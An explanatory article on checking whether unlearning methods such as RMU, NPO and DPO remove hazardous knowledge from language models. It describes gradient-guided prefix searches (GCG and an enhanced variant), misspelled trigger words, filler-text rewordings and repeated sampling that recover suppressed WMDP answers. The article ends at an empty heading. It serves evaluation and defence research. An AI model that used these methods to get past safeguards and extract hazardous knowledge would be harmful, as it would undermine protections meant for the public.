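# Prompt optimisation and weight pruning as tests of whether hazardous knowledge has been unlearned

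## What is unlearning of hazardous knowledge, and how is it usually tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some of what it learned and keeps the rest. It began as a response to privacy laws in Europe and California, which let people demand the deletion of their data, including data already used to train a model. Safety researchers later adopted it to remove hazardous knowledge. A language model trained on much of the internet has also been trained on papers about dangerous viruses and guides to breaking into computers, and its developer may want to remove what it learned from them before releasing it to the public.

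After unlearning, a model fails exam questions on the dangerous subject, but it may still have the knowledge and no longer show it. Researchers try to find out whether the knowledge is gone by using recovery probes, which test whether it can be brought back. Some probes search automatically for a prompt that brings the answers back. Others delete a selected part of the model, or train it a little further, and then repeat the exam.

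### Why developers want more than refusals

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it declines dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that unlearning would make jailbreaks pointless, because the model would no longer have the knowledge to reveal. They also considered filtering dangerous texts out before training, but a hostile customer can put the material back by fine-tuning. A company that serves its model over the internet can apply unlearning as the final step, after any such fine-tuning.

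A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Tokens are the short pieces of text, each a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes tokens, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A gradient measures how much a chosen score would change if each weight, or each part of the input, changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights in small steps.

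### The ideal, and why it is hard to check

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as successful if the unlearned model behaves like a second model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The retain set is the training data of the base model (the model before unlearning) minus the forget set, which holds the texts whose content the model should lose.

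Unlearning is meant to avoid training from scratch, so a developer rarely has a second model, trained without the hazardous data, to compare with. The ideal is also harder to define for hazardous knowledge. A person's medical record is a definite item in the data, whereas "dangerous virology" is a whole field spread over an unknown number of documents. Li and colleagues want a method that is given a limited sample of the field, in practice the forget set, and generalises from it to remove the rest.

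Defining unlearning by how a model behaves is also a problem because the behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) discuss Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, a method that puts a small detector in front of an unmodified model and scrambles the input whenever it detects a forbidden subject. The method gets excellent scores on the standard test of hazardous knowledge, but Łucki and colleagues decline to call it unlearning. They propose a stricter criterion for safety, under which unlearning has failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy, provided the method either leaves the weights alone or changes them using data that contains almost no information about the removed subject. The proviso is needed because training a model on virology could teach it the subject even if its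 earlier knowledge had been removed.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by depth. In behavioural suppression, the model stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the knowledge grow weaker. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The survey covers work up to mid-2026, and none of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting.

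### What RMU, DPO and NPO do to a model

Nearly all the methods train the model to minimise the sum of two numbers, called losses. The forget loss is low when the model fails on the forget set, and the retain loss is high when training has damaged the model's other abilities. The methods differ mostly in what they count as failure on the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published along with their test, works on activations. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and then keeps it fixed. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes its activations at one chosen layer towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a long vector in that direction. When it reads harmless text, training holds the activations where they were in the base model:

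$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{base}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model under training, $M_{\text{base}}(t)$ is the corresponding activation in the base model, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. The later layers then receive noise instead of usable activations, and the model writes gibberish. Łucki and colleagues describe the effect as close to a switch, because once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the activations are disrupted for every token that follows.

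RMU updates only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. The other layers keep the base model's weights, so they still store whatever they stored about viruses. Li and colleagues recognised this, and wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an ordinary way of training a model's manners. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a means of training on people's preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and the loss is

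$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from where it began. For refusal training the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is the correct answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes likelier relative to the answer. A model can satisfy that with all its knowledge in place, which is why Łucki and colleagues use DPO as a yardstick: if an unlearning method yields to pressure as easily as refusal training does, it is hard to see what it has added.

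Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes out of DPO by deleting the preferred response. What is left is an instruction to make the forget-set answers less probable than the base model made them. The older way of doing this was gradient ascent, which runs training backwards by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues show why it goes wrong. The loss has no ceiling, and each step pushes about as hard on an example the model already fails as on one it still knows, so after a short while the model produces nonsense on every subject. The NPO loss is

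$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods start with the same step. With $\beta=1$, the factor falls to about 0.67 when the answer is half as probable as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so the steps become very small once the example is unlearned. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

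NPO, unlike RMU, has no built-in restriction to three layers, so it could in principle reach the stored knowledge in any layer. But its loss depends only on output probabilities, which a model can lower in many ways. Shankar and colleagues conclude from the literature that gradient ascent follows a new path instead of reversing the original training, and leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

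In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They find that adding a single word from the forget set to a harmless question can spoil an unlearned model's answer. The model evidently still detects such words. This is a reason to suspect that the knowledge survived, but not proof, because a model can detect a word without retaining the facts that go with it.

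### WMDP, MMLU and letter scoring

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li and colleagues had experts write its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Of these, 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark is a proxy because publishing truly dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it.

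The experts also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy, though it comes from one model and one method. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker needs, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

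The forget set for biology consists of the research papers that the question-writers worked from, and the one for cybersecurity of documents from the code-hosting site GitHub. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than harmless biology texts. RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common, since training on related texts tended to restore the removed knowledge.

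Researchers test general ability separately with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 tasks. A high average score can hide losses in particular subjects. For example, RMU barely changed Zephyr's overall MMLU score but sharply lowered its scores in introductory virology and computer security.

Both exams normally use letter scoring. The evaluator shows the model a question with options A to D, reads the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This method is designed to get an answer even from a model that would have refused, since knowledge behind a refusal may still raise the probability of the right letter. The alternative, text scoring, judges what the model writes. Blind guessing earns 25%, so results should be compared with that score rather than with zero. A fall from 64% to 30%, for example, removes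 34 of the 39 points the model had above chance.

### A worked case: Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU version released by that method's inventors and trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves. Both NPO and DPO need questions with answers, so they had a GPT-4 model write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each collection of WMDP documents. For DPO on hazardous questions, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected response was the correct option. Plain NPO wrecked the model in early trials, so they added a retain loss.

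| Model | WMDP-Bio | Change | MMLU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.4% | | 58.1% | |
| RMU | 29.9% | −34.5 | 57.1% | −1.0 |
| NPO | 29.5% | −34.9 | 52.1% | −6.0 |
| DPO | 27.9% | −36.5 | 49.7% | −8.4 |

They concentrate on biology because the base model scores much closer to chance in cybersecurity, at 44.0% in Li and colleagues' measurements. That leaves little accuracy for unlearning to remove, which makes the results noisy.

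These results are good by the usual standard, and RMU's is very good. The base model scored 39.4 points above chance, and RMU removed 34.5 of those points while lowering MMLU by only one point. Of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr, the best reduced biology accuracy only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU by about seven points. RMU also worked on bigger models, reducing Yi-34B's score from 75.3% to 30.7%.

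But DPO has the lowest biology score in the table. DPO is refusal training, which unlearning was supposed to improve on, and there is no particular reason to think that teaching a model to refuse deletes its knowledge of virology. Some of the drop may be general damage, since DPO's MMLU score also fell. Even so, judging removal by low WMDP scores would mean ranking refusal training first.

This could result from the format of the training data. Łucki and colleagues wrote their questions in the same format as the exam, and the rejected response began with the correct letter. DPO and NPO therefore used thousands of examples to train the model directly not to give the correct letter after a dangerous question. In principle, learning only that could bring the model's accuracy most of the way down to 25%.

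With RMU the score is ambiguous for another reason. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared the raw scores that unlearned versions of a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to the four answer letters. NPO lowered all four scores to similarly low values, while RMU kept them fairly close to the original model's scores but changed the order of the letters. In the paper's example, both unlearned models picked the same wrong option, so letter scoring could not distinguish them.

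Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer off a model's activations, on every layer of the RMU models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. The result does rule out one simple kind of masking, in which a linear probe could still read the answer from the activations. However, RMU works by scrambling activations on hazardous text, so a probe should pick up noise even if the untouched layers could still produce the answer from unscrambled activations. When Łucki and colleagues applied recovery probes to the three Zephyr models, much of the lost accuracy came back.

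Even before any probing, there is weak evidence that the three unlearned models retain a little hazardous knowledge. Random guessing on 1,273 questions should score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, and all three models score above that range. The evidence is weak because a model that always chose the same letter would score the share of questions for which that letter is correct, which could be more than a quarter.

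The same two benchmarks are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and measures its success by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. Its models again include Zephyr-7B.

### Who could apply the pressure

How much any of this matters in practice depends on who has hold of the model and what they can do to it.

Most people can only send prompts to a model through a website or a programming interface and see the text it returns, sometimes with token probabilities. RMU was designed to defend against this kind of user.

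Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights, and a customer could try to train the hazardous knowledge back in this way. Li and colleagues leave this case outside their threat model because the company can always run the unlearning again just before it serves the customer's version. This safeguard works only if the company actually does so for every customer.

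Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can compute gradients, watch and alter activations, delete weights and fine-tune as much as they like, and the developer can't intervene afterwards. Li and colleagues claim only that unlearning keeps such a model from being dangerous as released, and say that it does not deal with people who retrain it. Shankar and colleagues define the middle category of attacker differently, by what the attacker knows about the model's design and its unlearning, but their strongest attacker also has full access to the weights.

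Łucki and colleagues assume this strongest level of access, plus a copy of the base model. This is a reasonable way to measure what the weights contain, though it would overestimate what a chatbot's ordinary users could do. Deleting weights and searching for prompts with gradients both require access to the weights, but the search produces text that anyone can then paste in front of a question, even without that access.

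## How does gradient-guided prompt search recover unlearned knowledge?

If an unlearned model still has the knowledge, the right prompt may bring it out, but there are too many possible prompts for a person to try by hand. In prompt optimisation, a researcher picks a score that improves as the knowledge comes back, and a program searches for input text that improves that score. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to make chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

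### How GCG works

GCG leaves the user's request as it is and adds a string of tokens that the program may change. It also needs a target, which is a piece of text that the model should produce next if the string works. Zou and colleagues used an opening sentence in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, since a model that has started to comply usually carries on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y^\star\mid x)$$

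where $x$ is the whole prompt, including the added string, and $y^\star$ is the target. If the model gives the target a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. A change to the string that makes the target ten times likelier lowers the loss by 2.3.

The search can't lower the loss by adjusting tokens slightly, as training does with weights, because tokens are discrete. One alternative is to test every possible swap of a single token and keep the one that lowers the loss most. For a 100-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means testing about 3.2 million swaps. A computer that tested 100 prompts a second would need almost nine hours to make one change, and a good string may take hundreds of changes.

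The program uses gradients to guess, with little compute, which swaps are worth testing. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at that token's entry. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in all 100 lists, which predicts the effect of each of the 3.2 million swaps. These predictions are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore uses them only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It runs the model on a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, measures the true loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Then it computes new gradients for the new string and repeats the process.

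The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available swap at each step without looking ahead, so runs from different starting strings can produce quite different final strings. GCG compares candidates from all positions at once, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks a position first and compares candidates only there. This seemingly minor difference had a large effect in tests on the chat model Vicuna, where GCG got the model to produce the exact target text for 88% of a set of harmful strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

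The same procedure can find one string that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues sum the losses over several prompts. They start with one prompt and add the next only when the current string succeeds on all the earlier ones.

### Why plain GCG failed against RMU

Li and colleagues tried GCG on an unlearned version of Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP, which they reworded slightly so that the base model refused to answer. GCG got past the base model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing on a data-centre chip. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the unlearning was resilient. They first reported the test for CUT, an early form of their method that pushed activations in a direction associated with being a novice, instead of a random direction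 as in RMU. Later papers cite it as a result about RMU.

The comparison used only two questions. It was also uneven, because the base model only had to stop refusing, while the unlearned model had to produce an answer from disrupted activations.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offered a mathematical explanation. Let $h$ be the activations at the layer where RMU does its work, and let $e_i$ be the list of numbers that describes the token at position $i$. Everything the later layers know about the prompt reaches them through $h$, so the gradient that GCG needs is a product of two factors:

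$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_h\mathcal{L},\qquad h= c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

On hazardous text, RMU holds $h$ at the fixed vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, so changing a token changes only the error. This makes the first factor, and therefore the gradient, close to zero. GCG uses only the order of the gradients, so their small size is not a problem in itself. But that order depends on leftover error that may have little to do with the answer, so the shortlists are not much better than random.

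They concluded that RMU is robust and described it as erasing the knowledge. The algebra supports only a much weaker claim, that the gradient gives this particular search no useful direction. It doesn't show what the later layers still store.

The derivation also assumes that RMU replaces the activations of every token in the text, but the disruption starts only at the first hazardous word. In one WMDP question that Łucki and colleagues examined, it started at the 23rd token, "vir", the first piece of "virulence". From there on, nearly all the tokens had activations pointing in much the same direction.

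The noise can also build up as the model writes. When they asked the RMU model how to protect yourself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelt a word, and was soon writing nonsense. They guess that each mention of a slightly dangerous subject in the model's answer added more noise, which made the rest of the answer worse.

Łucki and colleagues then gave the RMU model the first part of a correct answer, and it still continued with gibberish. Plain GCG only tries to make a model begin with certain words. The right opening is often enough to get the rest of the answer from a refusal-trained model, but it was not enough with RMU, so they judged that a straightforward use of GCG was "doomed to fail". GCG would therefore be expected to fail, as Li and colleagues had found, whether or not the model still had the knowledge.

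### How the enhanced search differs

Łucki and colleagues' enhanced GCG puts the string before the question. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so a piece of text can affect only the activations that come after it. A suffix therefore can't change how the model processes the hazardous words in the question, but a prefix could, in principle, keep it from recognising them as hazardous.

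They also gave the search more to aim at. Besides the loss on a target text, which they took from the base model's own output, they added a term for the distance between the unlearned model's activations and the base model's. Leaving out some scaling factors, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{i} w_i\,\big\lVert M^{(l)}_{\text{unlearned}}(t_i\mid p)-M^{(l)}_{\text{base}}(t_i\mid p)\big\rVert^2$$

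where $p$ is the prefix, $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text that follows it, $M^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $w_i$ is a weight. For RMU, they computed this term over the question as well as the answer, and gave early tokens more weight because noise that starts early affects everything after it. The term can improve long before the output makes any sense. A prefix that delays the noise by a few words brings the two models closer together and lowers the loss, even if the answer is still gibberish. Plain GCG would give such a prefix little or no credit.

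Matching activations comes from FLRT, a 2024 search method by Thompson and Sklar that compares the model under test with a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. For an unlearned model, the base model can serve as the comparison because it already answers the questions. In FLRT, the comparison model doesn't receive the added string. Łucki and colleagues gave it the prefix too, so the target activations change with the prefix, and found that this worked better. In theory, a prefix could then lower the loss by disrupting both models in the same way, but it would be unlikely to raise the exam score, which is how they judged success.

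The search requires the base model, or a substitute made by fine-tuning the unlearned model to remove its protections. An outsider may have neither, but a developer checking its own unlearning will normally have the base model.

The search produces a universal prefix, one string placed before every question. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six WMDP questions that the base model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, then tested it on the whole exam. Six questions out of 1,273 can change the biology score by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all of a large improvement must come from questions that the search never used. A single string is unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of them.

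### What it recovered

The table gives the accuracy of each altered version of Zephyr-7B with and without a prefix. The recovered share is the accuracy a probe regains divided by the accuracy unlearning removed. The base model scored 64.4% in biology and 42.6% in cybersecurity.

| Method | Bio, no prefix | Bio, with prefix | Recovered share | Cyber, no prefix | Cyber, with prefix | Recovered share |
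|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 51% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 43% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% | 33.5% | 36.7% | 35% |

The gains in biology are large. The search did not change the weights, and 54% is well above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option exam, which suggests the knowledge was still in the model. The search also recovered more of the accuracy lost to RMU, which plain GCG had failed to break, than of the accuracy lost to ordinary refusal training. This is evidence against the claim that unlearning makes jailbreaks pointless.

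The ranking of the three unlearning methods is less reliable than the gains. Łucki and colleagues studied RMU closely before designing the search, and some of the search's features, such as the extra weight on early tokens, were specific to RMU. They used a more general version on the NPO and DPO models. A search designed around either of those methods might have recovered more knowledge.

The cybersecurity results are weaker, but there was also less to recover. RMU had removed only 14.9 points, and the NPO and DPO models trained for cybersecurity had each lost about 10. With 1,987 questions, chance can move a score in this range by about two points either way, so DPO's gain of 3.2 points is modest evidence at best. RMU's gain of 7.6 points is too large to attribute to chance, though its score remained well below the base model's.

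### Chat formats and fluent answers

Zephyr is a chat model, so its inputs normally contain special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An evaluator can include or omit these markers when presenting an exam question, and Łucki and colleagues found several strings that worked well in one format but not in the other. The largest gap was about 20 points, for the RMU model, which scored 51.4% with the markers and only 31.2% without them, barely better than with no added string. A universal prefix, which works across questions, may therefore still depend heavily on how the evaluator formats them.

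This doesn't undermine the main result, because searching for prefixes that work in the chat format gave similar scores: 51.4% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 47.8% for DPO. But someone who copied a published prefix into a different chat program might see it fail and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

The suppression can depend on the format in the same way. An early DPO model, trained only on examples with the markers, scored 28.7% with the markers and 46.8% without them, so leaving them out recovered a good part of the score without any search. For the final DPO and NPO models, the researchers put the markers on a random half of the training examples.

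A more important limit is that these scores only measure whether the model picks the right letter, which it may do without being able to write a useful sentence about the subject. To see how often this happened, Łucki and colleagues collected 24 prefixes that they had optimised on the RMU model and that varied widely in accuracy. They let the model write 50 tokens after each question and measured the text's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high and ordinary prose scores low.

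In the chat format, perplexity fell as accuracy rose, but only up to an accuracy of about 40%. Above that, the prefixes that restored the most correct letters often did not give the most fluent text. The prefixes that gave the most fluent text varied greatly in accuracy. It was fairly easy to find a prefix that made the RMU model discuss the question confidently, but what it said was often wrong.

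A prefix that raises the exam score to 54% doesn't necessarily make the model a helpful assistant again, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell its fluent wrong answers from its right ones. Both problems make the model harder to misuse. But its multiple-choice answers are better evidence of what the weights contain than a cooperative tone is. A test based on tone would count confident errors as recovered knowledge, and would miss knowledge in a model that could pick the right option but not explain it.

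### What happened when others repeated the search

Two other groups have run enhanced GCG on unlearned models, with very different results. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used the code that Łucki and colleagues had published. Dang and colleagues ran the attack in their later paper on random perturbations. All the figures below are for biology.

| Who ran the search | Unlearned model | No prefix | With prefix |
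|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Public RMU version of Zephyr-7B | 29.9% | 53.9% |
| Diamant and colleagues | The same public RMU version | 31.7% | 36.4% |
| Dang and colleagues | Another RMU version | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Łucki and colleagues | NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% |
| Diamant and colleagues | A different, public NPO version | 25.3% | 51.7% |
| Dang and colleagues | NPO with one kind of retain loss | 27.0% | 52.9% |
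| Dang and colleagues | NPO with another kind of retain loss | 28.8% | 32.2% |

The first two rows are the most informative because the final scores differ by 17.5 points even though the weights were the same and the search was nominally the same. With identical weights, the gap can't come from a difference in the model's knowledge. A greedy search can get stuck, and a different starting string, a different sample of questions or slightly different exam wording could each account for some of the gap.

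Diamant and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the low scores that RMU's unlearning is much more robust than that of the other methods they tried. This can't be right for Zephyr, since an earlier search had already reached 53.9% with the same weights. Their case is stronger for Llama-3-8B. Enhanced GCG raised the RMU version's score only from 25.0% to 28.1%, while it raised the score of a version unlearned with another method, OrthoGrad, from 27% to 62%, not far below the base model's 69%. But their RMU training also cut Llama's MMLU score from 60% to 40%, and a model with that much general damage might fail the biology exam for reasons unrelated to successful unlearning.

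Results from Dang and colleagues are further evidence that luck affects prompt search. They tested each unlearning method with and without their own modification, which adds a little random noise during training. With the modification, the score that enhanced GCG reached rose from 30.9% to 42.8% for RMU and fell from 52.9% to 32.4% for one of the NPO models. But deleting selected weights from the ordinary and modified versions of that NPO model restored accuracy to 55.9% and 55.8%. Both versions evidently retained about the same amount of knowledge, and the prompt search missed most of it in the modified one.

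These repeat runs also make NPO look less secure than it first did. Łucki and colleagues had seen signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO, partly because it resisted most of their probes, including this one, better than RMU did. In the later runs, a prefix recovered more knowledge from some NPO models than from RMU. The models were not identical, so this doesn't settle which method is better, but it is a reason not to rank methods by a single run of a prompt search.

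### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation is a test that someone designs for a particular defence after working out how it operates. Łucki and colleagues take the idea from computer security, where researchers have often broken defences that had survived every standard attack. One of their examples is a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner got round ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs.

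Standard GCG failed against RMU because RMU happens to spoil the signal that the search relies on. The search succeeded once its designers knew about RMU's noise and roughly where it started, and had chosen an objective that rewarded delaying it. Łucki and colleagues warn that any unlearning method based on noise can get a misleadingly good result when tested with standard GCG.

Another of their experiments shows how much understanding the defence can help an attack. They suspected that RMU depended on recognising particular words, so they broke up the words in the exam questions by inserting stray characters at regular intervals. Accuracy hardly changed. They then used the model's activations to find the words that triggered the noise, and altered the spelling of only those words. At the best setting, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the base model's accuracy on the same altered questions.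 They had chosen the alterations for Zephyr, but the same questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, by up to 29%.

A prompt search can miss the best prompt, so its score is a lower bound on what prompting could recover. A high score can show that the unlearning was shallow, but a low score may only mean that the search used the wrong objective or starting string. A low score is stronger evidence of unlearning if the testers understood the defence, designed the search around it and ran it many times.

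This makes it hard to turn prompt search into a standard benchmark. Diamant and colleagues propose WMDP++, which scores a model by the highest accuracy that any of several attacks achieves. This is sensible because one successful attack is enough to show that knowledge remains. But for every unlearning method, they matched activations at the same three layers, which are the ones RMU alters in Zephyr. A fixed set of attacks makes scores easier to compare, but a developer could then produce a method that defeats those attacks and leaves the knowledge in place.

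## What can prompt search recover without access to the weights?

An ordinary chatbot user can't run Enhanced GCG, which needs the unlearned model's gradients and the base model's activations. The user can still reword a question, ask it hundreds of times, or have a second model keep rewriting it until the answer is correct. Some of these methods recover a lot, but a correct answer proves less about what the model knows when the method has more freedom to tailor its wording to that one question.

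### Fixed rewordings

The simplest probe applies the same change to every question, without any search. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They translated the questions, rewrote them as poems or conversations, removed the technical terms, or put unrelated filler text in front.

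Most of these prompt changes had little effect, except on ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM trains a model to respond to forbidden subjects roughly as the base model would if told it was a novice, and Fan and colleagues place it in the same family as DPO refusal training. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the base model. Filler text in English or Latin raised its score to 39%, and filler in a third language raised it to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The same filler raised the scores of ELM versions of three other models by 18 to 25 points.

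This is unusually clean evidence that the knowledge was still there. The filler can't contain the answers, because it has nothing to do with biology, is the same for all 1,273 questions, and wasn't optimised against the exam. With the filler in place, linear probes could also recover the right answer from the ELM model's activations. It is unclear why one language works so much better than the others. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the text splits into tokens may disrupt whatever pattern triggers the suppression.

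Rewording the prompts barely changed RMU's letter score on Zephyr, which stayed between 27% and 34%. TAR, a method that adds training against tampering, also resisted the rewordings, as did several others, but some of these models, including TAR's, had lost general ability. Jang and colleagues suspect that part of their resistance comes from this damage.

They also describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust, which is too strong. They tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and Łucki and colleagues had already raised that same model's score to 53.9% with an optimised prefix.

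### How a format error can pass for ignorance

Someone without access to token probabilities has to grade what the model writes, which may not be a single answer letter. Letter scoring avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues counted an answer as well formed only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D. Fewer than 40% of the RMU model's answers met this condition, and the rest were gibberish, explanations or refusals.

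If a grader marks all malformed answers as wrong, the RMU model scores 14.3%. That is well below chance, so it can't measure how little the model knows. The model loses most of these marks by failing to name a letter. Of its well-formed answers, 38.7% are right. Letter scoring gives 30.2% for the whole exam.

Rewording a question could restore the format of a model's answers and be mistaken for restoring its knowledge. Translating the questions into one language raised the share of well-formed answers from 37% to 52% and the written score from 14.3% to 17.6%, but the letter score didn't change. Jang and colleagues think many of the recoveries reported in earlier work restored only the format.

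On the questions where the RMU model gave a malformed answer, letter scoring picked the right letter 25.2% of the time, which is chance. The letter probabilities therefore gave no evidence that the model still had the right answers, at least under the original wording. Its 38.7% accuracy on the other 470 or so questions is too high for guessing and suggests that part of the knowledge was never suppressed, possibly because those questions contain fewer of the words that trigger RMU's noise.

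Letter scoring has its own weakness, because it forces a choice on a model that would otherwise have declined to answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, added a fifth option to the biology exam, an apology for not knowing the answer. The base model chose it 12.4% of the time, RMU 62.5% and NPO 94.2%. The usual letter score therefore compares four options that the NPO model would rarely have picked. The paper also shows a case where the RMU model chose the wrong letter but gave part of the right answer when it wrote freely.

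### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Most unlearning tests switch this randomness off and take the likeliest token every time. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this misses knowledge which the model expresses only occasionally, and they propose a measure of what a persistent user would see:

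$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

where $S_j$ scores how far the $j$-th response reveals the answer, from 0 to 1. If each response either reveals it or doesn't, and does so with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. An answer that appears once in a hundred responses has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in a hundred tries.

On WMDP biology questions, the RMU model's score rose with the number of samples, while the NPO model's stayed at 26%. The NPO model's written answers were mostly gibberish, and a judging model detected no hazardous knowledge in them.

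A rising score doesn't by itself show that the model kept any knowledge, because repeated guessing can also raise it. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option exam will find the right answer to about 94% of the questions within ten tries each. Measuring how much of the rise is luck requires a comparison with a model known to lack the knowledge.

Reisizadeh and colleagues have such a model for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about made-up authors. They could train it only on authors outside the forget set. The table shows how often at least one response gave the right answer.

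| Model, on TOFU | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |

The model that was never trained on the facts still produced 62% of them in 128 tries. Many of the questions are about things like an author's genre, which a model can guess. NPO's 74.5% is about 12 points above this baseline, and BLUR-NPO scores below it. No such baseline exists for WMDP, since nobody has retrained Zephyr without the virology data.

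### Adaptive search with a second model

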